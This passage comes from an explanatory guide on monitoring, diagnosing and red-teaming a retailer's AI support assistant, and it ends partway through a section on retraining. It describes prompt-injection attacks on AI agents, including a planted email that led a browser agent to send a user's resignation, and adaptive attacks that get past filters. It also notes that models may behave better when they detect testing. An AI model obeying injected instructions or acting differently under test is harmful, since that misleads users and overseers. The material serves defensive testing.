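| Model | The rented model's or classifier's own errors | Failures persist after the team has ruled out the rest |

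This order puts quick checks and reversible causes first. It also fits Microsoft's incident data, in which Chen and colleagues attributed 27.2% of severe AI incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customers' incorrect use and 12.7% to operating errors. These categories account for all the incidents, and none is for an outdated model. But the data come from a company that hosts models, and gradual decay seldom causes the sudden failures that engineers record as severe incidents. The retailer's fraud classifier may well decay in ways that these figures don't cover.

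Timing can suggest a cause but can't prove it, especially if several things changed on the same day. The team should replay the failed conversations, reversing one change at a time. If restoring the old prompt fixes them and restoring the old search settings doesn't, the prompt change is probably the cause. Each version needs several runs because the answers vary.

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints from users that its coding tool, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. The team compared types of hardware, tested successive versions of the Codex program, reviewed two months of prompt changes and compared the raw input that reached the model. It found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which it removed, and a bug that made the model switch languages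 mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also found that users' setups had become more complex and that quality fell when Codex had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly. It ruled out the prompt changes and two extra newline characters in the input as causes. The team concluded that several smaller problems rather than one large one explained the complaints.

OpenAI's investigation missed another fault, which johnzfitch traced in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a release of October 1, 2025. A security measure silently removed settings that some users' programs needed to find fast mathematical libraries, and in one benchmark the work took 11 times as long. OpenAI merged a fix in January 2026, more than two months after publishing its investigation. The fault appeared only on computers with certain setups, so tests on OpenAI's own infrastructure were unlikely to reveal it. After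 closing an investigation, a team should keep looking at reports that its findings don't explain.

A vendor's status page is worth checking early, but it may not give the cause at first. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from October 27, initially listed three affected services and a "potential issue" but gave no cause. Asking the vendor may not help either. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about changes they had detected, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

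### Repairing, verifying and recording

A repair should remove the cause. If the assistant gave wrong answers because a help article was outdated, the retailer should correct the article instead of contradicting it in the prompt. Microsoft treats lists of blocked inputs as a stopgap for the same reason, and allows days or weeks to fix the underlying problem. The retailer also has to find the customers who received wrong answers and resolve any problems those answers caused.

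The team should test the repair repeatedly, because an intermittent fault may not appear in a single run. To keep the chance of missing a remaining fault below 1%, it needs 21 clean runs if the fault appears in 20% of runs, and 90 if it appears in 5%. It should then run the full test set, because a repair can break something else. After that, it should watch live traffic for a period set in advance and restore permissions only if the indicators stay normal.

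The record should show when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when the team limited the harm and when the repair took effect. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a blameless review, which looks for weaknesses in the process and not for someone to punish. The review should also give each follow-up task an owner and a deadline. One useful task is to write a troubleshooting guide. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved incidents faster when they had one, though such guides may be more common for familiar problems that are easier to fix anyway.

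### Anthropic in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in its serving infrastructure.

| Bug | Began | Effect | Fix |
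|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Corrected from September 4; complete on Anthropic's own platforms by September 16 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rolled back September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25–26 | The system sometimes discarded the most probable next word fragment | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12 |

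The routing error affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Even if all of those requests had failed, an average quality score would have dropped by less than one percentage point, too little for the retailer to detect in a weekly sample of 400. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too, so some people were badly affected while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

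An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024 for a similar fault and removed it the following August because it believed it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable word fragments. With this bug, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic later switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

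The incident continued after Anthropic found one cause. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to an update of its serving software, which it had rolled back. The routing error was still affecting Sonnet 4 at the time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had given new versions to small groups first. According to its postmortem, the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Specific examples from users helped Anthropic separate the bugs.

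Anthropic said it would run more sensitive evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy and added a test for unexpected characters.

### Anthropic in March and April 2026

The second case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Here Anthropic found three changes to the product around the model.

| Change | Released | Effect | Fix |
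|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | Faster but less capable answers | Reverted April 7 |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 | A caching bug made the model forgetful and repetitive | Fixed April 10 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | April 16 | Worse code | Reverted April 20 |

Anthropic began investigating user reports in early March but again found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. At first, its own use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

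In tests of the first change, medium effort scored slightly lower and was much faster, and Anthropic wrongly judged that users would prefer it. Better tests alone would not have prevented this mistake about what users wanted.

The second change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison, a software developer, had 11 open. He estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones, so tests of new sessions would have missed much of his everyday work.

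The prompt line was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, then reverted the change after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Users did much of the diagnosis, and Anthropic credits those who sent feedback or posted examples its engineers could reproduce. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the tool had begun to edit code before researching it properly. InfoQ also mentions a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the announced revert. Teams should check what the model receives after a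 rollback.

The delay also made some users trust Anthropic less. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just an explanation weeks later. A team that doesn't yet know the cause can still tell customers it is investigating.

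Anthropic announced that more of its staff would use the same version as the public, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it would also use gradual releases and soak periods, in which a new version runs for a while before wider release.

Retraining would not have fixed any of the six faults in the two cases, because none of them was in the model's weights. Anthropic released the prompt line together with a new model, Opus 4.7, and the evaluation showed the same 3% drop for that model as for the older Opus 4.6. A retrained model would also have performed worse on the wrong server or without its earlier reasoning.

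### Change logs, version tags and gradual releases

A change log lists in one place every change that might alter the feature's behaviour. Each entry records when the change was made, who was responsible, the reason for it and how to undo it. The retailer's log should include changes made outside the AI team, such as edited help articles, new products and sales campaigns. When an alert arrives, staff can start with the entries just before the trouble began. They should check routine changes too, because one of these spread Anthropic's routing error.

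The assistant should tag every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, help articles, search settings, filters and tools that produced it. Suppose wrong answers rise from 8% to 10%. If the tags show 8% wrong with the old prompt and 16% with a new one that handles a quarter of traffic, the new prompt accounts for the whole rise (0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 16% = 10%). Tibo reports that in OpenAI's Codex investigation, a new feedback tool similarly let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it.

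A tag should identify the exact model version, because one marketing name can cover several. In August 2026, OpenAI announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while Codex continued to use the July version under the same name (*GPT-5.6*, 2026). The tag should also record the model that answered, which may differ from the one requested. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the log of a response. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company reroutes some requests as a security measure and was still adding user notices about this to its products.

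If the vendor changes a model without labelling the change, the retailer can't detect it from even an exact model name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's ordinary outputs. It searches for prompts on which tiny changes to a model greatly alter the mix of answers, then sends those prompts repeatedly and compares the results over time. The researchers tried the test on 131 endpoints, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives. The retailer could use it to detect that the model had changed, but not to determine whether its answers were worse.

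Gradual releases make diagnosis easier because the old and new versions run at the same time, with similar customers. In a canary release, a small share of traffic gets the new version first. If the retailer gives a new prompt to 10% of customers for a day, about 286 conversations will use it. If the prompt doubled the share of wrong answers from 8% to 16%, the model judge's pass rate would fall from 89% to 83%, a drop of more than three standard errors. About 23 more customers would get a wrong answer, compared with 229 in a full release. A fall of two percentage points would be too small to detect in a day, so subtle changes need a longer trial. The retailer should also avoid releasing several changes to the same customers at once.

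### An incident at the retailer

On a Tuesday in late November, the retailer extends its 30-day return period for Christmas. Customers who buy something on or after November 1 can return it until January 15. At 1:50 p.m., the marketing department publishes version 12 of the help article on returns, but forgets to mention the November 1 condition. All figures here are illustrative.

At 9:00 on Wednesday morning, the daily check shows that 21 of Tuesday's 210 refunds broke the rules, when two would be normal. The payments manager opens several and confirms that the assistant accepted returns that were too late. She declares a level 1 incident. By 9:25, the engineer on call has changed the refund tool so that staff must approve every payment. The approvals take staff about seven hours a day, at two minutes per refund, but the assistant can keep answering questions.

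The version tags show that 19 of the 21 refunds followed answers based on version 12 of the article. The prompt, refund tool and vendor's model have not changed. Staff replay those 19 conversations with a dummy account. The assistant grants 17 refunds with version 12 and none with version 11, so the article is almost certainly the cause.

Restoring version 11 stops the late refunds, but that version has no Christmas extension, so the assistant would wrongly tell customers that they can't return November purchases in January. The retailer uses it only until noon, when version 13 is ready with the missing condition. Staff replay each of the 19 conversations five times, add questions about November purchases and run the full test set. They continue to approve refunds until Friday evening. They reject five of the 500 that the assistant proposes in that time, which is the normal rate.

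The assistant paid 32 late refunds, totalling €576, and the retailer lets the customers keep the money. Staff also use the tags to find 45 customers whom the assistant had told they could return older items but who had not yet received a refund. The retailer honours those promises.

In the review, the team notices that the fault lasted about 19 and a half hours before anyone limited the harm, and that nobody knew about it until the last 25 minutes. Faster diagnosis would have saved very little time. The team therefore changes the refund check from daily to hourly, and the marketing department must now run the questions about return periods before it publishes a new version of the article.

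## Running a periodic red-team exercise

The support assistant's indicators measure what customers happen to do, so they can easily miss a failure that takes an unusual request or a determined attacker. Suppose five customers a week use a trick that gets them a refund they aren't owed. A random sample of 400 of the 20,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including any of them. If the refund records look normal, the daily check won't reveal the trick either. In a red-team exercise, testers try to find such tricks on a copy of the assistant that can't pay out real money.

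Microsoft has had a team for this work since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Only 24% of the products were bare models, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The rest were apps, plugins and copilots built around a model, like the retailer's assistant. Team members wrote the paper, and it reports lessons and cases, not measured effects, so it is better evidence of how to run an exercise than of how much harm one prevents.

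Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed industry cases and research and found little agreement on what the term even covers. They argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", and they offer a bank of questions for planning an exercise. A fixed procedure with written results also makes it harder to pass off a few hours of casual probing as a test. For the assistant, the steps could be:

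1. Update the threat list from recent incidents and changes.
2. Fix the scope and the rules.
3. Choose the testers.
4. Replay the suite, which is the collection of attacks and failures from earlier exercises.
5. Search for new failures.
6. Grade the results.
7. Repair the weaknesses.
8. Retest the repaired assistant.
9. Add the new findings to the suite.

### Threats, scope and rules

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with a possible harm and working backwards to how someone might cause it. Testers who start from a list of known attacks can easily spend a week getting the assistant to say rude things, which would embarrass the retailer but not harm its customers.

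The possible harms change little between exercises, but new ways to cause them appear, and the team can find these in its incident records and change log. The Christmas incident showed that a carelessly written help article can trigger improper refunds without any attacker. If customers can now upload photos of damaged goods, the testers should test those uploads early. In one Microsoft operation, a model that usually refused typed harmful requests often complied when the request was part of an image.

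| Harm | Who might cause it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refund outside policy | A fraudster | A dummy account receives a refund that its order doesn't allow |
| Privacy leak | A fraudster, or a customer who mistypes an order number | One dummy customer sees another's details |
| Dangerous advice | A customer with a nut allergy | The answer contradicts the product label |
| Unfair treatment | A customer who writes in Spanish or imperfect English | The assistant refuses valid claims more often than the same claims in fluent English |

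Most of these failures can happen without an attacker. Microsoft's testers pose as both ordinary and hostile users, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when a system produces harmful content for someone who never tried to get it. The testers have also checked how chatbots respond to people in distress, including someone who has lost a loved one. A shop's chatbot will also encounter people in distress, for instance when a customer wants to return a present because the person it was for has died.

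Unfair treatment is harder to test because one wrongful refusal doesn't show that the assistant treats a group worse. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias by writing prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. They generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled them by hand. The retailer can submit the same valid refund claims in fluent English, in Spanish and in English with a learner's mistakes. If the assistant refuses five of 50 claims in one version and 12 of 50 in another, the gap could be due to chance, so the testers should try more claims before drawing a conclusion.

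People from the affected groups may notice failures that other testers would miss. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups tried to get a language model to produce harmful responses. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The participants found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing, and one asked to stop ten minutes before the end of a 45-minute session. Testers should be able to take breaks or stop. Microsoft also gives its red team mental health support.

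The exercise should test the whole assistant, because the weakness may not be in the model. In a video application, Microsoft's testers found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems through a specially made file. For the retailer, the exercise covers the article search, the refund tool, photo uploads and the fraud classifier. The test copy needs the same prompts, filters and permissions as the live assistant, or the results may not apply to the live version.

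The team should agree on written rules before testing starts. Testers use only dummy accounts and orders, stay within a spending limit and don't attack the vendor's own servers without its permission. If they come across a real customer's data, they stop and call the security lead. They report any serious weakness the same day instead of saving it for the final report.

### Human, automated and outside testers

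Automated testers can make far more attempts than people. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 security challenges on a platform run by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, while those who worked only by hand solved it 47.6% of the time. Automation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since people who write attack programs may also be more skilled and persistent. On some challenges that called for creativity, users who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast.

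*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a program on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The program used a language model to improve on earlier attacks, with up to 800 tries per scenario. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them took part and the program had only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. For a retailer with two or three testers, these individual results are more relevant, and they suggest that a good tester and a good program are about equally effective.

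People and programs tend to find different weaknesses. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss strange-looking inputs that programs find, while programs don't naturally produce some human strategies, such as spreading an attack over several messages. Microsoft's team uses its open-source tool PyRIT to vary prompts, run attacks and score the responses. The team still relies on people to decide which risks matter, judge specialised subjects such as medicine, and recognise what is offensive in other cultures.

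The retailer could start with an engineer who runs the automated attacks, a support agent who knows the stories customers tell, and a Spanish speaker. At least one tester should not have helped build the assistant, because its builders may share the assumptions that caused its weaknesses.

Outside testers bring more variety. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against AI agents. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each of the 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so real attackers would probably succeed less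 often.

A few creative people can account for much of what a large group finds. In Dziemian and colleagues' results, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A small internal team could easily have no one who would think of such an attack.

Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* prices an outside assessment at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for a full one. That may be more than the retailer loses in a year to fraud through the assistant. The retailer could therefore reserve outside tests for changes that increase the potential harm, such as a much higher refund limit or access to stored payment cards.

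### Replaying the suite and searching for new failures

The testers replay the suite first because it takes little effort and shows whether old weaknesses have returned. This is especially useful when the vendor has changed the model, since a newer model isn't safer in every respect. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking prompt injection and that the model handled self-harm risks less well. It also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the next version of Mythos was the company's most robust model yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

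Suppose the retailer's suite has 100 attacks and the testers run each one five times because results vary. In the last exercise, 10 of the 500 attempts succeeded, and in this one 20 did. The success rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time even if nothing had changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from slightly below zero to about four percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 4%, the testers would need about 1,140 attempts in each exercise.

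This calculation treats all 500 attempts as independent, which they aren't if each attack runs five times, so the testers should also check the results for each attack. If the ten extra successes come from two attacks that used to fail every time and now succeed every time, those two weaknesses have almost certainly returned, even though the total is inconclusive. If the extra successes are spread over ten attacks, one each, the testers should run those ten again.

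After the replay, the testers spend most of their time searching for new failures. They should try simple methods first, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations, and real attackers are more likely to use them. The researchers also recommend combining weaknesses in different parts of a system. For example, a tester might learn from one answer how the assistant checks order numbers and then use that knowledge to ask for a refund on someone else's order.

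Testers should log every attempt, including failures. Without the failed attempts, the team can't calculate a success rate or tell whether a threat produced no findings because the attacks failed or because nobody tried them. When an attack works, the tester should vary the wording, language and product to see how general the weakness is.

### Grading, repairing and retesting

The assistant's final message isn't enough to tell whether an attack worked. In Gray Swan's competition, a successful attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in the final message to the user. So in most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a model judged its reply.

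When successes are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose that five of 500 attempts succeed and that the judge detects almost all of these but also mistakes 2% of the failed attempts for successes. It will report about 15 successes, of which about ten are false. Staff should therefore check every reported success by hand, along with a sample of the reported failures.

As with answer quality, the judge's error rates can differ between the old and new vendor models, which can make one look safer than the other when it isn't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes different kinds of errors on each system, so the average measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

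The team should decide what to repair first based on how much harm each weakness could cause and how much effort it takes to exploit. An attack that takes a person 200 attempts to win an €18 refund is a minor problem, unless a program can make those attempts overnight. An attack that reveals a customer's address is serious even if it rarely works. The team should also check whether each successful attack set off an alert. If an attack didn't, the team needs to add an indicator or detector as well as repair the weakness.

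At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and the product teams fix them. The retailer can divide the work the same way, so that testers have no reason to overlook problems they would have to fix. Where possible, the fix should limit what the assistant can do. If the payment system rejects refunds after the return period, no clever wording will get the assistant to pay one. An extra line in the prompt or a filter for suspicious text is quicker to add but much easier to get around.

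Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, typically because they had tested against fixed sets of known attacks or weak automated ones. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers used far more computing power and expertise than most people trying to get free goods from the retailer would, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. But a filter that blocks every attack in the retailer's test suite may do little to stop an attacker who studies the filter.

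The retest should therefore have three parts:

- The testers run the original attack many times.
- Someone who knows how the repair works tries to get around it.
- The testers submit ordinary requests to check that the repair hasn't made the assistant less useful.

The third part can show that a defence makes the assistant much worse at ordinary tasks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39% with one of the filters. For the retailer, a filter that rejects any photo containing text would also reject photos of parcel labels. If the retest finds a new problem, the team repairs the assistant and tests it again. Microsoft used several such rounds to make its Phi-3 language models safer. Fixing some weaknesses may require retraining the model instead of changing the system around it.

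### What a success rate can show

An exercise in which no attack succeeds doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would all fail 4.9% of the time (0.99 to the 300th power). So 300 failures with no success are consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The upper limit on the rate after n failures and no successes is about 3/n, so the testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

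Even a 1% success rate can be a serious problem because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%. If the retailer locks an account after five suspicious requests, the chance falls to about 5% per account, although a fraudster can open more accounts. On Dreadnode's platform, only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

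Real attempts usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within a given number of attempts:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Calculated for independent attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |

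The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but greatly overstates the risk for 100. A likely reason is that some targets can be broken quickly while others withstand almost every attack. The retailer should therefore measure success after repeated attempts instead of calculating it from a single attempt.

The result also depends on the environment in which the model operates. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor's figure for another product is therefore a poor substitute for testing the assistant with its own tools.

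Success rates are comparable only if testers had similar opportunities and counted successes the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. Huang and colleagues used the most promising of 392 outputs for their own method but only a single output for the older one. Chouldechova and colleagues also submitted 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with no attack technique. At a setting that makes answers more random, at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests.

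Their review also found that some of those 160 requests were harmless, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, so answering them wasn't a safety failure. The retailer could likewise mistake a refund for a successful attack when its policy lets staff make an exception.

For each result, the exercise report should therefore give the number of attempts, the number of tries per target, the version of the assistant, what the testers knew and what counted as success. The upper limit from 300 failures applies only to attacks like those the testers tried, not to new kinds invented later. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they would with real customers, so a clean result may understate the risk.

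### OpenAI's Atlas browser

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, in October 2025. The agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so a prompt injection in an email or web page could make it act against the user. Outside researchers demonstrated such attacks within weeks of the launch.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used an attacker model to look for further weaknesses. OpenAI trained this language model by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that worked against the browser agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker model could try a draft in a simulator, which returned a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The attacker model used this record to revise the draft, often several times. Outside attackers don't see the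 agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI hoped its own attacker would stay ahead of them.

The attacker model found a new class of prompt injections, including strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Some injections led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

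OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks, focusing on those that still worked. By December 22 it had released the retrained version to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. When OpenAI sees attackers use a new technique on real users, it can imitate that technique in the same process.

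The case shows that an automated attacker can find weaknesses that people have missed and that a company can respond quickly with a repair. It is weaker evidence that the repair made users much safer, because OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), the security researcher Charlie Eriksen argues that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He wants much clearer limits on what such agents may do and whose instructions they follow.

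Models have since become more resistant. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that no attack on its Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

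The retailer can copy part of OpenAI's method by having a language model write attacks, run them on the test copy and use the tool logs to improve them. It can't retrain the vendor's model on the results, so it has to repair the parts it controls, such as the refund rules and the material the assistant reads. It should also send the findings to the vendor, which may be able to fix the model for everyone.

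### Keeping the suite useful

The team should add each new finding to the suite as a test that someone else can repeat. The entry records the possible harm, the set-up, the attack, what counts as success, the assistant's version and how many runs succeeded. It should also include a few variants of the attack, so that the team can't pass the test by blocking one phrase. The suite should also cover failures without an attacker, such as a wrong answer about allergens.

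Only the people who need the suite should have access to it, because it is also a set of instructions for attacking the assistant. Dziemian and colleagues took similar care with their data. They published 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but on none of the commercial ones, and privately gave each developer the attacks on its own models.

Like the nightly test set for answer quality, a fixed suite of attacks is good at finding regressions but is a poor measure of overall safety. The team fixes the weaknesses that the suite exposes after each exercise, so the attacks' success rate should fall towards zero even if the assistant has many other weaknesses. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but 96% of their adaptive attacks.

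Attacks can also become too weak to test newer models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. If the retailer fills its suite with old public attacks, a good score may show only that the vendor's model already resists those attacks.

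Gray Swan repeats its competition with new scenarios and current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the end of 2025 and August 2026. New scenarios keep the test relevant, but they make it hard to tell whether a lower attack success rate reflects safer models or harder tasks.

The retailer can keep its old attacks unchanged and give testers the same amount of time in each exercise to search for new ones. It should report the two results separately, because a rise in the number of old attacks that succeed suggests a regression, while the new findings show which weaknesses testers can still discover. The testers can also withhold some attacks from the people who write the prompt and filters, to check whether a fix works on attacks those people haven't seen.

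The team should remove a test when its target no longer exists, for instance after the retailer stops accepting photos, but not just because the attack has failed for two years. Anthropic's compiler bug surfaced when the company removed a workaround it thought it no longer needed, and an old attack on the assistant could start working again after a similar change.

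## Deciding when to retrain

Retraining means fitting a model again on newer data. It can repair some of the weaknesses that indicators and red-teaming reveal, but it costs money, takes weeks and may introduce new faults. It won't fix a broken data feed or a bad prompt, so the retailer should rule those out first.

The decision to retrain mainly concerns the fraud classifier. For the rented model, the nearest equivalent is switching to another version or vendor, and most of the cost comes from testing the replacement and rewriting the prompts.

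### How fast models decay

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets from weather, hospital operations, airlines and finance. They ran thousands of simulated deployments, each time training a model on a year of data and measuring its error at a later date. Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes.

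That figure counts any decline, however small, so it doesn't show how many of the models needed retraining. Some models hardly changed for years, some declined slowly, and others worked well for a year and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can't explain a model's failure or be enough to decide when to retrain.

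Later studies found that models decay at very different speeds. Decay can be fast when opponents adapt. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), malware detectors trained on data from July and early August caught only 60–75% of malware in some weeks of October, while detectors trained on September data caught more than 95%. *LAVA* (2024) describes a model that predicts how long virtual machines will run. The model stays accurate for weeks but needs retraining about once a month to remain at its best.

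Medical models can last longer. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied models that predict suicide attempts from a large hospital group's health records. They measured how much of the AUC above 0.5 (the level of guessing) older models had lost compared with models trained in the same year as the test. Models trained on all the data available at the time lost about 5% after two years and 12% after eight, while models trained on a single year's data lost more than 17% after eight. During this period, hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes and the pandemic changed what drives suicide risk.

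*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten models that predict retail sales, using data from Walmart and from 46 mostly online retailers. Each model forecast sales for a year under retraining schedules ranging from weekly to never. Without retraining, the error of the central forecast rose by less than 5% for all but one model. Estimates of the range of possible sales, which retailers need to set safety stocks, worsened more on the Walmart data. Zanotti attributes the stability to demand patterns that changed little during the test.

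The fraud classifier is probably more like the malware detectors than the sales forecasts, but the retailer can measure its decay directly. To do this, the retailer trains copies of the classifier on data that end at different past dates and tests them all on the same recent month. If copies whose data end 10, 20 and 30 weeks before that month get 5%, 6% and 7% of decisions wrong, the error rate rises by about 0.1 percentage point a week.

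### The break-even interval

The classifier makes 20,000 decisions a week. If an error costs €20 on average and the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage point a week, each week brings 20 more errors and €400 more in losses than the week before. Let d be this week-on-week increase in losses, and c the full cost of retraining, including data preparation, testing and release.

If the retailer retrains every T weeks, the extra loss from ageing starts at zero and climbs to dT a week, so it averages dT/2. The cost of retraining, spread over the interval, is c/T a week. Together they come to

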